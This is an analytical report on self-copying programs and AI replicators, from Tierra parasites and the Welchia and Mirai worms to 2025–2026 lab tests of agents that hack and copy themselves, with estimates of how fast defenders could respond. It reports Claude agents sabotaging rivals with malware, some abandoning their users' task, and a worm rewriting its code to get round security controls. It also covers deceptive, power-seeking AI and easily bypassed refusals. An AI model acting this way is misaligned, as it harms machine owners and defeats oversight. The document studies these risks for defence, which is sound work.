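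The argument assumes that replicators make heritable errors, that they compete for limited resources and that defences always put a replicator at some disadvantage. Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper, accepted most of the evolutionary reasoning but rejected the claim that it follows from the laws of thermodynamics. He also suggested a possible exception, a stable mixture in which some replicators are perfectly defended and parasites live on the rest. Koonin and colleagues replied that they saw no evidence that such a system was plausible, and that they did not claim a mathematical proof.

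Even if the argument is right, parasites don't necessarily contain their hosts. In most environments there are 10 to 100 virus particles for every cell, yet cells live almost everywhere. The argument also doesn't cover replicators that don't evolve. Computers can copy a file exactly and check the result with little computation, so a worm may produce billions of copies without a single working mutant.

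### Parasites in a sealed computer

The biologist Thomas Ray saw parasites evolve among computer programs. His *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, worked out its length, requested a block of memory that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as a separate program.

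Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could read and run one another's code. They competed for memory and processing time. When memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mainly the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

Ray built mutation into the system, which flipped random bits in memory and made about one error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. That is one copying error for every 12 to 31 copies of the original program. By van Nimwegen's figures, *E. coli* makes about one error per 1,000 copies of its whole genome.

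Parasites typically appeared within a few million steps, which took Ray's laptop less than an hour. One arose when a single flipped bit made the marker in front of a program's copying code match the marker at the program's end. The program therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions, and its offspring lacked the copying code. They could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying code. In *parasites* (1996), Ray reports that such programs copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had about half as much to copy. Koonin and colleagues describe the same process, in which deletion produces a shorter and faster replicator.

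| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 80 | Ran its own copying code |
| First parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own code and resisted the first parasite |
| Later parasite | 51 | Got round the host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Ran its own code and also took over parasites' processors |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Needed similar programs next to it |
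| Cheater | 27 | Intercepted control as it passed between social programs |

A hyper-parasite is a parasite of parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, that code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

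The first parasites had not eliminated their hosts. They could reproduce only with a host's copying code nearby, so when hosts became scarce, most parasites died without reproducing, and the hosts recovered. Parasites also stopped the most competitive hosts from crowding out the others. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 lengths, and only 8 lengths survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 survived, counting the parasite.

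None of this reduced the total number of self-copying programs by much, though enemies changed which programs filled the memory. The memory stayed about 80% full throughout, because Ray's deletion rule and the fixed amount of memory set the limit.

Ray kept Tierra inside a simulated computer partly for safety, since programs evolving on real machines might become viruses or worms that are hard to eradicate. But real machine code might not have evolved, because almost any random change breaks it. Ray therefore designed a language that tolerated random changes better and had only 32 instructions. Its programs found code by matching short patterns instead of giving exact addresses, which also let parasites find their neighbours' copying code. Tierra shows how readily parasites can arise where conditions favour evolution, but Ray thought ordinary computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve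 at all.

### Whether AI agents undergo natural selection

AI agents might evolve more easily than computer worms, because a language model can rewrite code without breaking it. Whether natural selection already acts on AI is disputed.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection applies to AI. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. AI systems differ, developers copy some more than others, and new systems keep features of old ones. Because natural selection often favours selfishness, Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to produce deceptive, power-seeking AI.

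"Selfish" here means any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, gives the example of AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody with foresight chooses what reproduces. People decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild, so AI is closer to a domesticated species. Market competition does not always reward danger either, since airlines have competed for passengers while flying became much safer. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because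 an army could breed it to kill.

An intelligent AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so such deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They concede that AI could become deceptive in some other way and still cause a catastrophe. Their reply therefore weakens Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation more than it weakens the case for worrying about deceptive AI.

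Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They find the comparison with domestication too reassuring, because selecting AI for cognitive ability may make it harder to control, whereas breeding cattle for milk does not. Boudry replies in the 2026 essay that chess computers far outplay people without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board.

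Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so no central breeder is in charge. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops to suit their own needs. Someone may well breed AI for scams or break-ins, but the harm would come from human intentions rather than blind selection.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose AI agents rewrite their own code, is harder to classify. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry considers it domesticated, because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become able to evolve.

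AI that escaped human control could also direct its own evolution instead of evolving by natural selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares the two processes in a mathematical model. Natural selection can take arbitrarily long to spread the best behaviour if few individuals start with it. When learning is effective enough, agents that direct their own evolution adapt faster in the long run. Such agents might also redesign themselves to shut out a parasite before it could evolve a way back in.

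The difference between breeding and blind selection weakens the hope that parasites will contain runaway AI. While people control which AIs get copied, there is no runaway population for parasites to limit. Once blind selection takes over, parasites may evolve, but the selfish traits that both sides fear may evolve too.

### Welchia against Blaster

People can also write a program on purpose to attack a self-copying one. Blaster began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. A week after Blaster appeared, someone released Welchia, also called Nachi, which could enter computers through the same flaw. Welchia deleted Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author programmed it to remove itself once 2004 began.

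Welchia removed Blaster from some computers and patched the flaw on some of them. It is hard to say how many Blaster infections this prevented, because owners were cleaning and patching their machines at the same time. Blaster was still infecting computers a year later.

Welchia also did serious damage. Each copy searched for new targets by sending large numbers of pings, which are short messages that check whether a machine is present. The traffic clogged networks, and the worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and a US State Department system for checking visa applicants. Administrators who had just dealt with Blaster had a second worm to remove.

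### Mirai and Hajime

Mirai spread in 2016 through internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders by trying common factory-set passwords. The hijacked devices formed a botnet, a network that its controllers can direct as a group. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimates that Mirai infected about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubled about every 75 minutes early on, and peaked at about 600,000 devices. In October 2016 attackers used Mirai devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, which made many popular websites hard to reach.

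Mirai also shut down other malware on the devices it infected and closed some of the channels through which it could get in. This helped Mirai keep control of the devices but didn't benefit their owners.

Hajime, which researchers discovered in October 2016, infected many of the same kinds of device. It blocked several channels that Mirai and similar malware used, and displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be a "white hat", or well-meaning hacker, securing systems. In 2017 the security company Symantec estimated that Hajime had infected tens of thousands of devices, and another, Kaspersky, counted almost 300,000.

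Hajime probably reduced Mirai's spread by blocking channels that Mirai used to infect devices, but the size of the effect is unclear. The protection ended whenever a device restarted, because restarting erased Hajime and reopened the channels. The device still had its weak password, so the first botnet to reach it could infect it. Researchers found no attack code in Hajime, but its unknown author could have sent some to every infected device at any time.

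### Claude agents fighting over a server

AI agents can improvise attacks on their rivals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of several of the company's Claude models. In each run, three copies of the same model each had their own virtual machine and shared a fourth. Each copy had to rewrite the shared machine's software in a different programming language, and started with no information that the others were there. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

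With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic reports that the agents used increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware.

The conflicts ended differently depending on the model. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the conflict did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent first locked out its rivals and later restored their access. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set them.

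### What a rival protects

Suppose one botnet holds 60,000 cameras and a rival takes over 40,000 of them. The first botnet has shrunk by two-thirds, but all 60,000 cameras are still under a stranger's control. Someone tracking only the first botnet might mistake this for containment. The cameras' owners are better off only if the rival does less harm or leaves the cameras more secure.

A parasite that slowed a runaway AI and did little harm of its own might help people, as a virus that weakens the chestnut blight fungus helped Europe's chestnuts. A rival that needs the same machines is less likely to help, because it also takes up processing time and its attacks on the AI may disable the machines they share.

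People could instead build defensive agents and run them on machines with the owners' consent. Those agents would protect the machines because someone had designed them to, and their success would depend on the designer's skill and speed.

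## AI worms and self-copying agents in laboratory tests, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 researchers built AI agents that break into one machine after another and leave working copies behind. In tests on isolated laboratory networks, the agents spread more slowly than earlier worms such as Code Red and Slammer, but each copy could work out its own way into an unfamiliar machine. Nobody defended these networks, so the tests did not measure how fast anyone would stop the agents.

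### Two kinds of AI replicator

An AI agent consists of a language model and some much smaller files. The model is a set of billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. The small files hold the agent's program, instructions and notes.

A weight-copying replicator copies the model along with the small files and runs it on the new machine. The model must be either stolen or open-weight (available for anyone to download). The new machine needs enough memory and processing power to run it, which for most capable models means a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Once a copy is running, it can carry on even if every AI company tries to block it.

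A file-copying replicator copies only its small files and relies on a model hosted by someone else. It can run on almost any computer with an internet connection, but it has to buy or steal access to the model, and the company hosting the model can cut off that access. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents of this kind, such as those that run on the OpenClaw software. One reader objected to the essay's name for them because they mostly copy code, memory and prompts.

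A shortage of suitable machines is the main limit on weight-copying replicators. File-copying replicators have far more potential hosts, but a few companies might be able to stop all these replicators at once. Most laboratory tests so far have involved copying a model.

### Testing the skills separately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing the skills needed for self-replication one at a time. Its RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies and keeping them running. The models did well at tasks such as renting computers, but struggled to set up copies on them and to keep their access. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

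AISI cautioned that a model able to do every task separately may still fail to do them in sequence. If copying takes eight steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each, it will complete all eight only 43% of the time.

Models' success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to an AISI report cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

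In March 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems tested could copy themselves without human help. A system based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded 70% of the time. But the researchers had given the agent direct access to the target, so it did not have to break in. Air and colleagues also cite a later study by another team, in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and given access to a cluster of machines.

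These results differ partly because some tests measure whether a model can copy itself, while others measure whether it tries to without being told. Whether it tries unprompted matters less for a worm that a person releases on purpose, as people did with every worm from Morris to NotPetya.

### Palisade's tests of breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested the two abilities together. They told an agent to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions it needed to act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

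| Model doing the copying | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 132 | 0 | 0% |

Refusals strongly affect some of these figures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and easy to get around, so refusals are a weak safeguard against someone who wants to create a worm.

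Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. Claude's 81% is therefore the rate at which a strong model set up a weaker one, and the next generation would have had only the weaker model's abilities.

However, the models improved quickly. Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% with version 4 to 81% with version 4.6, released nine months later. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded in 13% of runs, while its predecessor of the same size never succeeded.

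Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, then Finland, then India, exploiting a different weakness each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. This single run shows that such a chain is possible, but not how reliably an agent can complete one. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, though the targets differed.

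### How many copies a day could produce

Palisade has also published a simulator of a worst-case outbreak, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. Any such projection depends heavily on assumptions about success. Almost 27 rounds of 54 minutes fit in a day. The table shows how many copies would exist after one day, starting from one, if vulnerable machines never ran out and nobody removed any copies.

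| Assumption | Copies after one day |
|---|---|
| Every copy makes another in every round | about 120 million |
| A third of attempts succeed | about 2,000 |
| 6% of attempts succeed | about 5 |
| Each copy makes one more and then stops, as in the test | about 28 |

The first row is an upper bound at this speed. No real outbreak could come close to it, because it would need 120 million vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues say one copy takes 30 to 60 minutes. At 30 minutes, perfect doubling would produce about 280 trillion copies in a day, far more than the number of computers in the world, so the supply of hosts would limit the outbreak long before then.

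Outside the laboratory, the hardest part would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent could both reach and break into, and Air and colleagues think so too. Palisade told the agents which machine to attack, and each target had a single, simple weakness and no defensive software. The targets also stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

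Another objection is that the models are so large that copying them takes time and someone may notice the traffic. Qwen3.5-122B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to transfer at a gigabit per second and more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits per second. Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move files this large. In some runs, agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the previous machine. Smaller models also reduce the problem, and the most successful Qwen model was the smallest one tested.

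Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI going out of control on its own than about criminals using agents to automate known kinds of attack. But a worm that a criminal releases may be just as hard to contain as one that an AI starts.

### The Toronto worm

A team led from the University of Toronto tested a worm on a more varied network in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). The network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines that included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. The researchers gave the machines many different weaknesses, both known software flaws and mistakes such as bad settings and default passwords.

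The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. It started on one machine with no information about the rest of the network, and nobody helped it after that. Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each.

On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 of the network's 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 (70%) and got working copies of itself running on 20.4 (62%). The researchers also say that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is the percentage it exploited of the 31.3 machines whose weaknesses it had identified.

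The copies made further copies, reaching about five generations per run on average and a seventh generation in two of the 15 runs. This is better evidence of sustained replication than a single chain of three hops, because the copies had to find their own targets and the experiment was repeated.

Most of the machines had no GPU and could not have run the model. The researchers designed the worm so that copies on these machines would send their queries to a model running on an infected machine with a GPU. The worm therefore combined features of both kinds of replicator. A few copies would carry the model and the rest would depend on them, but no company could cut off their access to it.

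The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of its attempts to gain control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, it had the right approach but wrote faulty code. It made up for this by trying again. If attempts were independent, three would give it an 82% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same machine are not fully independent, since some machines are harder to break into than others.

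### Why one patch does not stop it

Code Red depended on a single flaw, so a computer with the right patch was safe from it. The Toronto worm instead examined each machine and devised an attack to suit it. Patching one flaw therefore protected only the machines that had no other weakness the worm could use, such as a default password, which no patch can fix.

Patching in general still works against such a worm. According to the researchers' online summary, the worm used publicly known flaws that nobody had fixed, along with common mistakes, and did not discover any new flaws. An organisation that had fixed all of these flaws and mistakes would have kept this version out. But fixing them all is much harder than installing one patch, and even one patch took more than two weeks to reach most of the machines that Code Red had infected.

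The worm could also exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. The researchers set up three extra machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and let the worm consult public information about them. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%. For two of the flaws, the worm needed only one document of public instructions, and it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts.

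AI worms could shorten the time that owners have to install a patch. Code Red's main outbreak began 31 days after the flaw it used became public, and WannaCry began 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. People needed much of that time to write the worms. Guan and colleagues say their worm can take in information about a new flaw within hours of its publication, though it needed someone else to find and explain the flaw.

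### What the Toronto network left out

Every machine in the network had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus or other active defensive software. Real networks mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones, so a worm would spend more time on failed attacks and be more likely to be detected. Every machine could also connect to every other. According to the online summary, even basic separation between parts of the network would have substantially limited the worm's reach.

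The main runs also made copying easier than it would be outside the laboratory. Guan and colleagues did not have enough GPUs to give each simulated network its own, so all the copies used a shared pool that was already running the model. The runs therefore did not test whether the worm could install its model on a new machine. In a separate test, it did so and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts. They say that the shared pool did not inflate the number of machines infected, but may have made the worm spread faster than it would for an attacker starting with one suitable machine.

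The worm also relied on specialised tools that the researchers had built for copying and starting it. The model kept making errors when it tried to set itself up on unfamiliar machines without these tools, but once it had them, it set itself up on 88% of the machines it had taken over. So a small open-weight model can drive a worm, but a skilled team still had to build the software around it. Guan and colleagues withheld details of that software and left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

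The worm took about five days to reach half of the network's 33 machines. Growth was roughly linear at first, then slowed when mainly the harder machines were left. This makes it risky to extrapolate to larger networks. At a constant rate of about 3.3 new machines a day, reaching a million machines would take more than 800 years. If the number of copies had instead doubled about every 30 hours, the worm would also have reached half the network in five days, but it would reach a million machines in about 25 days. About five doublings are enough to fill a network of 33, so an experiment of this size can't show which pattern would hold on the internet.

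### Spreading across household devices

A replicator that needs a data-centre GPU has fairly few possible hosts. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic tested whether cheap devices could serve as hosts instead.

Fifteen off-brand Android television boxes, bought for about $55 each, shared the work of running an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, which was too large for any single box's memory. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of a word, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The Toronto worm called its model hundreds of times for each target. If an attack took 300 answers of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need more than four days to produce them. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a replicator would take days to double.

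The researchers also tested models on unfamiliar hardware, and one with 9 billion parameters got another small model running on eight of nine types of device. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

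Zhou and Freeman tested the whole process on eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other trial, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small weight-copying replicators may be possible soon after.

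According to Nolan, the software entrepreneur Gregory Kurtzer replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. Because of the instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether an AI would decide to spread by itself, but a criminal could give the same instructions. The missing password is a more serious limitation. Zhou and Freeman accept that it makes their results an upper bound, and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

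Critics also objected that the controlling model, GLM-5.2, ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). It was installing a different model, with only 8 billion parameters, on the eight machines, so the test in effect copied a model that was not directing the spread. If someone had disconnected GLM-5.2, the smaller model would have had to continue the spread, and models of that size could not yet do the whole job.

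Saxton's own small test illustrates how hard it is to find a model that is both fast and capable enough. A model with 1 billion parameters ran on a cheap home-automation computer and produced about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the larger model on the television boxes. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for others, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't listed. A model that makes such mistakes is unlikely to complete a long series of steps on an unfamiliar machine.

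Household devices are plentiful and often insecure. Kimwolf, a botnet with no language model, infected more than two million of them at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. According to the Chinese report, Zhou and Freeman calculated that two million such devices, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model and together produce about 80,000 tokens a second, as much as 40 H100s, a common data-centre GPU. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be nearer 52,000.

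Either figure is small for two million devices. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, 40 such GPUs would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour. A replicator like this would have little computing power, but it would be worrying because it would have no central point to shut off.

### How the speeds compare

| Replicator | Doubling time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 37 minutes | measurements of the 2001 outbreak |
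| WannaCry | about 1.2 hours | an estimate for the 2017 outbreak |
| Conficker | about 3 hours | early sensor counts in 2008 |
| Palisade's agent | 54 minutes if every attempt succeeds, about 2.2 hours if a third do | three hops between prepared machines |
| Toronto worm | about 30 hours, if growth were exponential | 15 runs on 33 machines |
| Replicator on household devices | a few days | Zhou and Freeman's projection |

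Palisade's agent would spread about as fast as WannaCry, but only if it never ran short of easy targets with powerful GPUs. The Toronto worm had to find its own targets and spread much more slowly. Slammer, whose infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, was more than 10,000 times as fast.

The Toronto worm was slow mainly because its model had to study each machine, make a plan and write code, whereas an older worm only had to send the same message to every address. Faster hardware and more efficient models would speed it up. If they made every step ten times as fast, a doubling time of 30 hours would fall to three.

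A slow worm can still reach many machines if it has more kinds of host. Code Red could infect only computers that ran one program with one flaw, and it infected about 360,000 before running out. An adaptive worm could infect any machine it can reach that has a known weakness it can exploit. A slow copy that goes unnoticed for weeks may also infect more machines than a fast one that people find within hours.

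### Adapting within one generation

Every copy of Slammer was identical, so a filter that blocked one could block them all. Living replicators change, but mostly from one generation to the next. For example, the bacteria on Baym and colleagues' giant plate could advance only after a mutant appeared. When the Toronto worm failed to get into a machine, it could examine what had gone wrong and try something else before making another copy. It usually lost only time when an attempt failed, while bacteria often die from a failed mutation.

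The comparison with ecosystems is weaker for AI agents because they can adapt within a generation. The rabbits at Lake Urana needed seven generations to become substantially resistant, but an AI agent might try seven approaches in an afternoon. Defenders can also adapt within a generation by learning or designing something, but this no longer gives them an advantage over the replicator, as it did with every earlier one.

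AI agents can also pass on what they learn. Copies of the Toronto worm shared the passwords they found, so a password found on one machine could immediately help the worm get into another. The notes in Anthropic's tests had a similar effect. This is close to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's warning that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits.

Copies that differ from one another are also harder to recognise. Palisade's agents chose different ways of moving files and configured each new machine differently. Such variation would weaken content blocking, which relies on copies looking alike and was the better defence in Moore and colleagues' simulations.

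Adaptation in these tests was limited. The model's weights never changed, so a later copy could have better information but no greater ability. The Toronto model also tended to keep trying ideas that had already failed, and the researchers had to write software that made it try something else. Because all the copies used the same model, they shared its weaknesses, such as difficulty with complicated websites and Windows. A machine that stops one copy for such a reason may well stop the others.

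Still, the worm several times rewrote its own code after a failure without being asked to, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was using. Guan and colleagues had expected that software inside an infected machine might not contain the worm, so they put all the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where it could not reach them. Conficker also disabled security software in 2008, but only because its author had programmed it to.

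## How quickly defenders could respond to a spreading AI

Nobody defended the networks in the laboratory tests, so the tests don't show how fast people could stop a self-copying AI outside the lab. That depends mostly on what the AI needs from others. If it relies on a model that a company hosts, the company can cut it off, perhaps within hours. If it runs an open-weight model on hijacked machines, the machines' owners would have to do most of the work of stopping it, and owners hit by earlier worms often took weeks or years to respond.

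### Where people could intervene

| Who could act, and how | File-copying replicator | Weight-copying, on rented machines | Weight-copying, on stolen machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider closes the account | works until the agent finds another provider | no effect | no effect |
| Hosting company shuts down the server | works | works | works only for machines in its own data centres |
| Payment company blocks the money | works unless the agent steals its access | works | no effect |
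| Network operator isolates the machine | works | works | works |
| Owner fixes the flaw | works only if the agent breaks into machines | no effect | protects machines it has not yet reached |

Model providers are best placed to act against file-copying replicators, because every copy has to keep sending them requests. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

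The remaining 8.5% matters more for a replicator than for a lone attacker, because a copy that finds a working trick can pass it to all its descendants. But if they all use the same trick, a provider that learns to recognise it can block them all at once.

An agent can also switch providers, so the slowest provider matters most. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day, and providers close its account after half a day on average. The reproduction number is then 0.5, and the agents die out. If one copy in ten ends up with a provider that takes 30 days, however, the average copy makes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.45 new ones, and the population grows even though most providers act within hours. For the population to shrink, the slow provider would have to act in less than five and a half days.

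Hosting and payment companies can stop agents that rent machines, whichever kind of replicator they are, but noticing them is harder. An agent that sends requests to a language model all day looks much like an ordinary web service, and many legitimate agents also run for long periods without supervision. Agents that pay in cryptocurrency are harder to cut off than those that use a credit card.

Closing an AI agent's accounts or cutting off its money does little once it runs an open-weight model on stolen machines, because it needs neither. If it downloads the model from a public website, the website could block the download, but copies that carry the model with them would keep spreading. Defenders would then have to isolate the infected machines and fix the security flaws in the others.

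Isolation might work better than expected against a replicator on household devices. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, each copy of the model needed fifteen television boxes. If network operators cut off 5% of infected boxes at random, only about 46% of the groups of fifteen would remain complete. Cutting off a small share of boxes could therefore stop many copies, unless the replicator's software could quickly find replacements.

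### How fast exploits and patches arrive

AI has greatly shortened the time between the release of a patch and the first exploit. Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program. According to Halstead and Righetti, this used to take days or weeks. They cite a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 flaws in the core of Windows made public over two months. The first was ready 31 minutes after the patch came out.

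Turning a demonstration exploit into a worm takes further work. Flaws in the core of an operating system often help only an attacker who already has access to the machine, so a worm would also need a way to get in.

Installing patches takes much longer than half an hour, though it has become faster. Halstead and Righetti collected these figures:

| Software | Period | How long installation took |
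|---|---|---|
| Various programs | 2008 to 2014 | 15 to 268 days to reach half of users, and 129 to 799 days to reach 90% |
| Windows 10 | 2020 | about a week to reach 90% |
| Windows | 2021 | a month to reach 80% to 90% |
| Microsoft Exchange email servers | 2021 | 10 days to reach 80%, and 23 days to reach more than 92% |
| Serious flaws found in paid security tests | 2025 | 37 days for the median flaw, down from 112 in 2017 |

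The two Windows figures, both from Microsoft, are slightly inconsistent. Owners of Exchange servers had an unusually strong reason to hurry because attackers were already using the flaws. The 2025 figure covers companies that pay people to test their security, and these companies are probably more careful than most. Halstead and Righetti found no comprehensive recent data, but their best guess is that patches for widely used software now reach 90% of machines in two weeks to three months.

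At those speeds, most owners would have been safe from WannaCry, which appeared 59 days after the patch, but much of that safety came from the attackers' delay. If an exploit is ready on the day the patch is released, even the owners of Exchange servers leave a fifth of them open to attack for ten days or more.

Household devices are harder to defend. The figures above cover software from companies that send out regular updates, but the maker of a cheap television box may never issue one. Even when Google fixes a flaw in Android, an off-brand box gets the fix only if its maker passes it on. An update also wouldn't fix factory-set passwords like those Mirai used to get in.

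Replacement is the only dependable remedy for many such devices. If owners replaced them evenly over five years, half the vulnerable devices would still be in use after two and a half years. A replicator that doubled every three days could double about 300 times in that period, so it would run out of devices long before the owners replaced them.

### How long defenders would have

As with the worm that doubled daily, an outbreak shrinks even without patches if defenders remove copies in less than about 1.44 times the doubling time (1 divided by 0.693). A copy that lasts that long makes one new copy on average.

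The table applies this to the speeds of WannaCry and the AI replicators. It also shows how many times each could double in 10 days, the time owners of Exchange servers took to patch 80% of them, and in 30 days, by which time most Windows users have a patch.

| Replicator | Doubling time | Average time to remove each copy | Doublings in 10 days | Doublings in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | 1.2 hours | 1.7 hours | 200 | 600 |
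| Palisade's agent, if a third of attempts succeed | 2.2 hours | 3.2 hours | about 110 | about 330 |
| Toronto worm, if growth were exponential | 30 hours | 43 hours | 8 | 24 |
| Replicator on household devices, assuming three days | 3 days | 4.3 days | about 3 | 10 |

Patching after an outbreak starts would be far too slow against Palisade's agent if the agent could find enough suitable machines. Patching within ten days would be soon enough against the Toronto worm, because eight doublings make only 256 copies, but thirty days would allow almost 17 million. Even the ten-day figure is optimistic, because no single patch would stop this worm.

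Removing copies looks more promising than patching. A company with a competent security team could plausibly find and disconnect an infected server within 43 hours. Halstead and Righetti note that modern security software checks for suspicious behaviour instead of known code, so it might detect one machine scanning the network or sending unusual amounts of data. Checking behaviour is especially useful against AI worms because their copies can differ from one another.

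The household replicator leaves the most time to respond, four days, but its victims are the least likely to use that time. Few people check whether their television box is infected, and an infected box may keep working normally. Internet providers could watch for infected devices and disconnect them, but nearly a million computers still had the Conficker worm after six years.

An attacker can also deliberately reduce the time defenders have to respond. Halstead and Righetti point out that a worm could delay damaging any machines until it had infected many. This delay makes the worm harder to write, but removes the disruption that led people to notice Slammer and the Morris worm so soon.

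### AI that finds flaws for both sides

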